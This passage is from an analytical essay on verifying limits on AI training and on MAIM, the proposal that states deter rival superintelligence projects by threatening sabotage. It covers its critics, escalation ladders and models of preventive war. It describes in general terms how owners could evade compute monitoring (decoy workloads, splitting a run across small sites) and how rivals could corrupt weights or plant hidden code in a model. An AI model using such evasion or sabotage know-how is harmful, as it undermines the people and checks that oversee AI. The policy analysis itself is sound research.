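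### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People who work on a training run can reveal its purpose, which cannot be read from a power meter. There are also many of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages or break into computers without anyone's permission. They already do this, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspections. An agreement could also let employees meet inspectors privately and reward those who report a violation. Inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their accounts.

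It is hard to say how reliable these methods would be. A government could entrust a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team. The team could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering, although people would still have to run the project and maintain the buildings. A state that learned of a run from a spy might be unable to share its evidence without exposing the spy.

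### What kind of run is it?

Monitors who find a large cluster must first establish whether it is training a model or serving customers. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, and it stays high for weeks. When a cluster serves customers, its power use varies more with the time of day. These patterns can distinguish the two in typical cases, but an owner could disguise them by giving the chips pointless extra work. A more reliable approach is to wire the chips permanently into small groups that can run a finished model but cannot exchange data with each other fast enough to train a large one.

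Reinforcement learning weakens both methods, because small groups of chips can do most of the computation and from outside it looks much like serving customers. However, the chips that generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning need regular copies of its continually changing weights, whereas a model that serves customers keeps the same weights for weeks or months. A network tap or a chip's own log might reveal these transfers, but a satellite would not. A rule that covers reinforcement learning therefore needs much more cooperation from owners than one that covers only pre-training. Some gains would escape both rules, because, as Daley points out, a reasoning model can gain new abilities without further training if it can use more computation when it answers.

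An owner might also divide one large run among many small sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would draw only about 1.4 megawatts apiece, well below the size that outsiders can easily find. Training across distant sites has usually been slower, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that it will work almost as well as training in one place. If they are right, inspectors will have to cover small data centres too, and someone will have to add up the parts of a run across several companies or countries. Chip tracking and informants would still help because neither depends on the size of a site.

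The hardest task is telling a dangerous project from a commercial one of the same size. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how arms inspectors used neutron emissions to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage. A model's weights have no comparable external signal that shows what the model will do.

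The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, goes further and rejects the whole approach (NIPP, 2026). It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons, so methods designed to count and limit weapons do not suit it. That is a good objection to any rule against "dangerous AI" that leaves the term undefined. It is a weaker objection to a limit on FLOP, which inspectors could in principle check, but such a limit would also restrict harmless projects and might miss a small, dangerous one.

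### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose two of 1,000 large data centres are running forbidden training, and a monitoring system detects 95% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. On average, it would flag about 22 sites, and about 20 of them would be innocent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has tested such a system at scale.

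On average the system flags 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 violators and 998 × 0.02 = 20 innocent sites. The chance that any given alarm is right is therefore

1.9 / (1.9 + 20) ≈ 9%

A government that attacked every flagged site would hit about ten data centres with no forbidden run for each one that had one. Monthly checks would produce about 240 false alarms a year.

A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, could examine only the flagged sites. It would confirm 1.9 × 0.95 = 1.8 of the violators and 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 of the innocent sites, so about 82% of confirmed alarms would be correct. But each violator's chance of escaping would rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

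| How the checks are used | Violators flagged, of 2 | Innocent sites flagged, of 998 | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Two independent checks, both must agree | 1.8 | 0.4 | 82% |
| Two independent checks, either is enough | 2.0 | 40 | 5% |
| Both must agree, but half of the false alarms have a shared cause | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

Adding methods does not automatically make alarms more trustworthy. If a government reacts whenever any one method raises an alarm, it will miss almost nobody but will accuse twice as many innocent owners. The improvement to 82% also depends on the two checks being independent. An infrared image and a power meter are not independent, because a busy commercial data centre could cause a false alarm in both. A power meter and an employee's testimony are a better pair, since they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

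A single alarm may justify a question or a visit, which does little harm if no forbidden run is found. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with requests for clarification, followed by a focused investigation. On these figures, a bombing would be hard to defend even after two checks had both indicated a forbidden run, because nearly one in five of these confirmed alarms would still be false.

### The observability objection

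The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks such errors could defeat MAIM, a proposal for states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that the United States and China would have to observe each other's progress accurately to know when to act, and that they probably cannot. Either might start a needless conflict by mistaking a national cloud-computing programme for a bid for superintelligence, or lose its independence by overlooking a real bid.

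Arnold gives several reasons for doubt. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because better algorithms, model designs or data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it and for leaders to decide what to do. Development is spread over many laboratories, and he expects Chinese laboratories to be harder for American agencies to penetrate than American laboratories are for Chinese agencies. Finally, espionage can cause a crisis, since a spy who can watch a rival's project can also steal from it. A state that fears sabotage has reason to hide its progress, which makes its rival's estimates less accurate.

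Uncertainty about speed could make both sides more aggressive. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better evidence or attack at once. Its rival knows this and may strike first.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They wanted states to develop ways to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services, and expected AI-assisted verification to help once development needed fewer chips. Arnold replies that nobody can rely on tools that do not exist and may arrive too late. Daley's answer is better, at least for the near future, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished.

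The DeepSeek case partly supports both sides. R1 exceeded the computation limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so such a rule could have covered it. But DeepSeek trained the underlying model on only about 2,000 chips, too few for outsiders to find easily. Arnold's objection is therefore strongest where a state fears any model above a fixed level of capability, and weaker where it fears a rival's bid for dominance, which should stay detectable for longer. Arnold does not reject MAIM, but he wants states to follow more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy, and to agree on clear thresholds for action.

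### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments would reduce the uncertainty, but governments would still have to decide how much they could accept. Daley illustrates this with the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they might also see things unrelated to testing. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

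Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not scientific calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and other matters, and they never resolved these differences. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspection visits.

Daley draws three warnings from this and later cases. The first is that inspections expose secrets. A data centre may use the same chips for permitted research, commercial work and intelligence analysis. An inspector who measures its total computation could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips for a crisis.

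Daley also warns that better technology does not remove the risk of monitoring exposing a laboratory's secrets. Software that can spot a forbidden run in power and network data can also reveal a laboratory's schedule, and a rival could store the data and analyse them years later with better tools. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools will let states and companies prove compliance without exposing their secrets. Daley thinks this remains unproven against a hostile government.

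His last warning is that domestic opponents can insist that any chance of evasion makes a ban unacceptable. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but it was difficult and would have left other traces. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also lists avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons of nuclear verification.

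These problems can make each other worse. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which increases doubt about its compliance. Its rival's politicians use that doubt to demand closer inspection, and closer inspection revives the fear of espionage. Daley suggests slowing this cycle by letting the inspected side check exactly what information leaves the building and having both sides test possible methods together before they negotiate.

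Such testing has worked before, but an international group of scientists took two decades to develop the methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley says that methods for AI are needed sooner. He also wants evidence while training is still under way, because the owner may have copied the model by the time the run ends. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urge the United States to speed up work on verification for agreements between countries that distrust each other. Funding so far has been small. Baker and colleagues report that research on tamper-resistant monitoring devices for AI chips received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, roughly the price of 130 H100s.

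## How the threat of sabotage is meant to restrain a rival

A government that detects a training run it considers intolerable will usually want the owner to stop before anyone has to attack. Against a nuclear-armed state, it has to rely largely on its own threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described how such threats might work. Most later writing on the subject responds to their proposal, MAIM. Under MAIM, a run is intolerable if it breaks a red line that a rival state has declared or implied, even if the developer's own government approved it.

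### Why a rival would fear success as well as failure

Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Suppose the United States is close to building it and China is some way behind. Even if the American developers kept control of the system, the United States could use it to invent weapons faster than China could copy them, and might find a way to disable China's nuclear forces. Better safety engineering would make an accident less likely but American domination more likely, so it would do little to reassure Beijing.

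American promises would not help much either, because nobody could enforce them once the United States had the upper hand. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the same point about Russia in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which they wrote to answer critics of MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, where Adam Khoja is a researcher.

How much China has to fear depends on the size of the American lead. Hendrycks and Khoja think a head start of a few months in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, could quickly put a developer far ahead of its rivals. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure. They estimated that China was only about six months behind, and thought that it could very likely steal an American model and keep enough of its nuclear forces safe to retaliate. Hendrycks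 and Khoja reply that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

Rivals also have the means to interfere. Large data centres are hard to hide or bury, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) the default condition because the motive and the means already exist without a treaty.

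There is little direct evidence so far that the threat of sabotage restrains rivals. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why states have not yet threatened or sabotaged one another's AI projects, apart from restricting exports. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr observes that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. Both governments might think differently if one side were about to pull far ahead.

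Wildeford and Delaney also found it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter on their article, apparently one of the original paper's authors, replied that it was both. The prediction is that states can watch and cripple one another's large AI projects and have good reason to. The recommendation is that they keep those projects vulnerable even if technology makes it easier to hide or protect them.

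### Five rungs of escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to begin with quiet measures and to escalate only if these fail. Their ladder has five rungs:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the weights, the training data or the training process so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station.
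4. Physical attacks on data centres, which the paper considers possible but probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Only the last rung relies mainly on deterrence by punishment. Espionage does no damage by itself, although the commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that stealing the weights could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

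An escalation ladder gives the developer several chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure works before trying a dangerous one.

### Keeping the threat stable

Without further measures, each side would have to guess what the other might attack and when. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance which projects would provoke which response. They also recommend letting rivals inspect one another's sites, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as an escalation.

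Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that a government that wanted MAIM to work should avoid giving its laboratories the highest level of computer security. A rival that can see into a project and disrupt it by hacking has less reason to bomb it. But the same weaknesses would make the model easier to steal.

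### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction (MAD) at almost every step.

| Step | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A project that could bring dominance or escape control |
| Warning | Minutes, from unmistakable launches | Weeks or months, from incomplete evidence |
| Threatened response | Destroying the attacker's country | Making the project fail |
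| Time of the response | After the attack has begun | Before the project is complete |
| What must stay secure or exposed | Retaliatory weapons must survive | AI projects must remain vulnerable |
| Effect of carrying out the threat | No gain for the victim | Delay or failure of the rival's project |

The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is what a state gains by carrying out its threat. A government that has lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the attacker's, so nuclear strategists have always had to explain why anyone would believe that it would retaliate. But a state that sabotages a rival's training run gets what it wanted in the first place, so each threat under MAIM is also a plan for prevention.

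Planting malicious code in a rival's data centre makes a threat of sabotage easier to believe, but also makes it harder for the developer to feel safe, because the hackers could use the code the next day. A state that expects its threat to fail has the same reason to attack as one that never issued a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, though most such attacks would be preventive.

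Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and check MAIM against them. They conclude that MAIM lacks clear red lines, clear visibility, clear attribution of attacks and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether a state's ability to retaliate would survive an attack, whether sabotage would succeed, and whether states could keep control of their own AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja think much of this comparison is mistaken. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a saboteur acts first, and that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. This addresses the points about attribution and surviving a first strike, but not the doubts about red lines, visibility and whether sabotage works.

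### How likely sabotage has to be

A simple test shows how strong the threat must be. Suppose that holding back is worth 0 to the developer, a successful run is worth G, and an attempt that ends in sabotage costs L. Let s be the chance that the rival detects the run and stops it in time. On average, an attempt is then worth

(1 − s) × G − s × L

The threat deters a developer who weighs gains and losses in this way if the result is below zero, which means

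s > G / (G + L)

To deter a developer whose gain from success equals its loss from sabotage (G = L), a rival must be able to stop more than 50% of attempts. If the gain is nine times the loss (G = 9L), the rival must be able to stop more than 90%. For example, a developer that stands to gain $90 billion or lose $10 billion would have an expected gain of $5 billion if it had an 85% chance of being stopped, and an expected loss of $5 billion if that chance were 95%.

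To stop a run, the rival must notice it early enough, decide to act, and carry out an attack that works. If each step has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have, the combined chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. That is barely enough when G = L. To reach 90%, each step would need a chance of about 96.5%.

The test leaves out attitudes to risk. The MIRI essay notes that leaders often avoid gambles that look favourable on average, particularly when they could lose a huge investment or start a war. Such leaders would back down at a lower value of s. But ambition or fear of a rival could make them take risks they would normally refuse.

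The most doubtful assumption is that holding back costs nothing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that appeared within days of the original paper, objected that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If holding back costs the developer F, the condition becomes

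s > (G + F) / (G + L)

If F equals L, as the commentary suggests, the right-hand side is 1. Even if sabotage were certain, the developer would be no worse off trying than giving up, so the threat would not deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined developer. The threatening state can aim its warnings at the most dangerous methods, especially a recursion, to push the developer towards safer ones. This also partly answers the RAND objection, although they don't present it that way. A developer that gives up only automated research keeps its chips, its staff and most of its business, so F is much smaller than L.

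A developer's cost of holding back, F, also depends on what its rival does. F is large if the developer expects to fall behind and be dominated once it stops, and a threat alone will not reduce it. The threatening state would also have to show that it was restraining its own programme.

### Red lines that are hard to see

Hendrycks has suggested that one red line could be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. He expects a recursion on this scale to take months and be visible to other states. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also treats sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology as critical capabilities.

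According to the MIRI essay, a state that waited for fully automated research would leave its response until almost the last moment. Abecassis thinks a recursion might move too fast for outsiders to notice and respond. He also expects developers to approach the line gradually, which strategists call salami slicing. AI systems already do part of AI researchers' work, and their share can rise a little with each new model, so there might never be a particular day when a foreign government could say the developer had crossed the line.

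A red line based on a model's abilities has similar problems. Training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, even if the developer doesn't intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and a foreign intelligence agency would know even less. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training.

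Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line as vague as "AGI" would not work, but think continuing talks could clarify a rough line. If talks fail, mild sabotage would show the developer that it had gone too far.

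Delaney gives a similar example. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if it knew they would never shoot.

These examples have a limitation. A rival loses little by leaving the power grid alone, so it doesn't need to know exactly where the limit is. An AI company wants to improve its models every few months and needs to know how far it can go. If the limit is unclear, the company may assume that the next small step is also safe, especially if nothing happened after the previous one.

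The MIRI essay also calls one of the original paper's arguments circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. But a state would find it hard to use threats to enforce a red line it cannot monitor, and it might need the inspections to do the monitoring. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would probably treat this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with espionage and gradually replacing it with agreed inspections, which assumes that spies can see enough at the start. Jason Ross Arnold, who raised the observability objection, doubts that they can.

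Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would be easier to monitor but would forbid much more. Suppose that G and L are both 10. If holding back means giving up only automated research, worth 2 to the developer, the rival must be able to stop more than 60% of attempts. If it means giving up all frontier training, worth 8, the rival must be able to stop more than 90%. An early line therefore helps deterrence only if better monitoring outweighs the greater temptation to cheat. Abecassis suggests combining the threats with an offer to share the benefits of AI with rivals, so that holding back would mean giving up less.

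### Threatening a nuclear power

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's AI project has to consider how the victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile attack on an American data centre would be even more provocative. They think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If American leaders believed this, they would ignore China's threat of sabotage.

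They also note that governments regard training AI as normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at another country's data centres is far outside accepted behaviour. For MAIM to work, both sides would have to start to see some large training runs as comparable to an act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so the early steps require no dramatic change of policy. They add that accepted behaviour can change as governments understand a new danger, and that few people in 1930 would have taken MAD seriously. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, which would make sabotage a kind of self-defence. Finally, they say a state can build credibility with small attacks before it threatens larger ones.

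Some of these replies are hard to combine. Sabotage that nobody can attribute carries less risk of retaliation, but the developer may not know whose red line it crossed or how to prevent another attack. It might even mistake the sabotage for a technical fault. If the attacker makes its responsibility clear, the developer is more likely to understand the warning, but also more likely to retaliate.

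Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American nuclear threat to show that a vague threat can deter. But if they are right, the same nuclear threat could also deter a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project, which is the kind of attack that MAIM relies on.

The mildest measures are probably the most credible and the least effective. Suppose a state is 95% likely to order a covert cyberattack that has a 40% chance of stopping the run, which gives a combined chance of 38%. If it is only 30% likely to order a missile attack that has a 90% chance of success, the combined chance is 27%. A state prepared to try the missile attack if the cyberattack fails would stop the run about 55% of the time, if the two chances are independent. A ladder of measures is therefore useful, but 55% is still well below the 90% needed when G = 9L.

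Even a credible threat could fail politically. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents of a settlement could portray it as weakness or surrender to blackmail. Delaney adds that China has often issued "final warnings" without doing much afterwards, so Washington might mistake a serious threat for a bluff. He also suggests that the United States could save face by slowing down and citing its own safety concerns as the reason.

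### Sabotage that only delays

Another objection is that most sabotage would only slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and restart from a saved copy. Operators could cut the power before malicious software damaged all their chips. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis recounts that players in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, often had the United States and China covertly sabotage each other's projects. Both countries carried on, but more slowly. He had not yet seen any amount of spying, hacking or bombing stop AI development in an exercise, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

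A delay changes the test because a developer that suffers sabotage can still win later. If it keeps a share d of the original prize, and holding back again costs nothing, the condition becomes

s > G / (G × (1 − d) + L)

If G = L and the developer keeps half of the prize after an interruption, the rival must be able to stop more than 67% of attempts instead of 50%. If G = 9L and the developer keeps more than a ninth of the prize, no threat of sabotage is enough, because an attempt is worth making even if the rival is certain to interrupt it.

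How much a developer still stands to gain after sabotage depends on what it is competing for. If it wants to dominate its rivals and leads them by six months, a six-month delay could remove most of its advantage, provided the rivals keep advancing. But the developer may see their progress as an attempt to dominate it. Delaney expects that China would provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. If other states mainly fear that the developer will lose control of a superintelligence, a six-month delay gives them six months to negotiate or find a way to prevent that loss of control, after which they may have to attack again.

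Sabotage can also make the finished model less valuable. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States could then hesitate to trust the model with military tasks, even if training finished on schedule.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a very determined state might carry on despite sabotage. They argue the threat would still be useful, because protecting a project takes money and effort the developer could otherwise spend on research. A developer that ignored demands for transparency and continued through several rounds of sabotage would also reveal its intentions, and other states could then justify stronger action.

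The MIRI essay concludes that if sabotage cannot reliably stop a project, the attacker has to make failure more painful by threatening other things the developer values. In the simple test, an attacker that can stop half of all attempts must make the developer's loss from failure (L) larger than its gain from success (G). When G is lasting dominance over the world, only something close to a major war would inflict a loss that large. Abecassis considers such punishment far more dangerous than denial because it is more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

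### Reasons to hide or rush

A developer that expects sabotage could also conceal its project, protect it, or hurry to finish before anyone attacks. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and, as Arnold also warned, misread what it saw. They called the possible result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Mazarr's summary of their argument, a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack.

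Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could refuse to accept MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting its data centres and keeping its progress secret. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM in which the two sides have not agreed on red lines or how to escalate.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A state that could not see what its rival was doing might still attack early. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose open war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that announced limits, talks and inspections would make such outcomes less likely.

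MAIM's advocates are probably right that the policy did not create the danger. But a government that openly plans to sabotage its rivals gives them another reason to hide, so the advocates also have to show that talks and inspections would reduce the risk by more than the threat of sabotage increases it. No state has tried the policy, and the tabletop exercises have not settled the question.

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, avoid falling far behind, and protect its society and data centres against attacks, partly by dispersing and concealing the equipment. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), similarly aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient,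 without disrupting American progress. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND commentary on MAIM.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace, because it encourages attacks instead of protecting each side's ability to retaliate. He thinks protected and dispersed data centres would make both countries calmer. Hendrycks and Khoja think a heavily protected project would instead frighten its rivals.

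This disagreement depends largely on how quickly one country could pull ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would need testing and factories would take time to build, so no single advance would give one country complete dominance. In that case, risking a war over one training run would be foolish. But if a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, a state that had promised not to interfere might have no acceptable way to respond. Neither side has strong evidence about the speed of such a transition, because no developer is known to have gone through one.

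### How likely MAIM is to slow anyone down

Delaney breaks the debate into three questions and gives a rough probability for each. He estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

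These numbers are Delaney's personal judgements, and he points out that the questions affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate fiercely. His estimate also covers only whether MAIM would slow American development. He treats whether the arrangement would then last for years as a separate question, which he thinks depends heavily on verification.

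Delaney does not say whether readers should hope for MAIM. Someone who thinks developers are very unlikely to make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who is more confident about safety, or more worried about nuclear war, may prefer that China not interfere. People also disagree about how bad it would be for the United States and China to share power over the long term.

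### Deterrence compared with racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) compare deterrence with trying to build AGI first. They argue that racing is against the interests of every major power, including the likely winner, because it would increase the risk of catastrophe, leave less time to make AI safe, and might not give the winner complete dominance. They recommend international cooperation and "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures". Their caution is understandable, because they also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI.

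Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Two states receive 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. They reject this picture because it understates the dangers of racing and because a state can influence whether its rival races.

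The threat of sabotage can make racing less attractive to a rival. Suppose a state that holds back can stop a lone racer with probability s. If it succeeds, the racer receives 0 and the state that held back receives 3, as if nobody had raced. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − s), which is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint if s is above 25%. Holding back against a racer is worth 3 × s, which is more than the 2 points from joining the race if s is above 67%. Above 67%, each state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. At 50%, a state would still do better to join a race that its rival had started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so these percentages are illustrations.

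## When a state would rather strike than wait

A developer under threat can still choose to start an unsanctioned training run. If it does, or if another government becomes convinced that it will, that government can attack, keep watching or tolerate the result. Political scientists have long studied this choice, mostly in relation to rising powers and nuclear programmes, and several writers have since applied their theories to AI.

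### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a settlement they would both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each 10. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both would gain from any division that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states that can make this calculation sometimes fight anyway.

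Part of his answer is that states have reason to hide or exaggerate what they know about their own strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct Russia's mistake, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with a secret and very capable AI system would have the same difficulty.

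The other part of his answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides agree about who is stronger. A rising state can promise not to use its future power, but it will have reason to break that promise once it has the power, and nobody can force it to comply. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues think American promises would not reassure China.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria, but it could have pushed much harder in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon claims only that this fear probably made German leaders more willing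 to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

### Fearon's condition for a preventive war

In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The model has four quantities:

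- p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war in the first period.
- p₂ is its higher chance of winning in every later period.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next period.
- c is the cost of a war to the declining state.

Once power has shifted, the rising state demands as much as it can without provoking a war, which is a share of p₂ + c(1 − δ). Before the shift, the best it can offer is to take nothing for one period. The declining state therefore compares two payoffs:

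war now: (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

peace: 1 + δ × [(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and cancelling the common terms shows that war is worth more when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

According to Fearon, a declining state attacks, roughly, if it expects to lose a lot of power compared with the harm a war would do to it.

Suppose p₁ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If p₂ rises only to 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005, so the declining state would not attack even if war cost it nothing.

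If p₂ rises to 0.95, the condition gives a wrong result. The left-hand side is 0.355 and the right-hand side is 0.01c, which implies that the declining state would attack at any cost below 35.5, more than three times everything in dispute. After the shift, a war would be worth 0.05 × 10 − c, or 0.5 − c, to the declining state. When c is above 0.5, this value is negative, and the rising state's demand in the formula exceeds the whole benefit. The rising state cannot take more than everything, so the declining state's later payoff cannot fall below zero.

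With that correction, peace is worth 1 to the declining state (one period of the full benefit, then nothing) and war now is worth 5 − c, so the state attacks if c is less than 4. The next table gives this limit for other values of p₂.

| Rising state's later chance of winning, p₂ | Declining state attacks if war costs it less than |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | Never attacks |
| 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 0.58 | 2.2 |
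| 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4 |

The limit stops rising at 4 because a state with war costs that high would already have no bargaining power after a shift to 0.60.

The losses from a war between nuclear powers could easily exceed 10, the value of everything in dispute. On these assumptions, the declining state would then accept a shift of any size. But the calculation depends on what leaders believe they would lose in peace. If they expect a rival with superintelligence to abolish their state, they may count its survival as part of what is in dispute, and even a terrible war may seem the smaller loss.

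### Why the speed of the shift matters

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that several apparently different causes of war have the same structure. War follows when one side gains more power in a single period than the two sides together would save by not fighting. If the rising state gains power slowly, it can compensate its rival a little at a time.

In the example, a single jump from 0.5 to 0.95 leads to war if c is below 4. If the same rise takes nine periods, in steps of 0.05, the declining state never attacks, because in each period the rising state can offer enough to make up for the next small loss. Mazarr's gradual path to superintelligence resembles the slower rise, and the recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja expect resembles the jump.

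Powell also changed how the model counts the cost of war. In Fearon's version the cost is a fixed amount, which becomes trivial beside the total stake if states care enough about the distant future. Powell instead assumed that war destroys a share d of all future benefits. If states are patient and the declining state makes the offers, it prefers war when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning. A war that destroyed 10% of the benefits would be worth fighting to prevent a rise of more than 11 percentage points. At 25%, the rise would have to exceed 33 points. If the two sides start with even chances, the rise cannot exceed 50 points, so a war that destroys more than a third of the benefits is never worth starting. Few people expect a nuclear war to destroy less than that.

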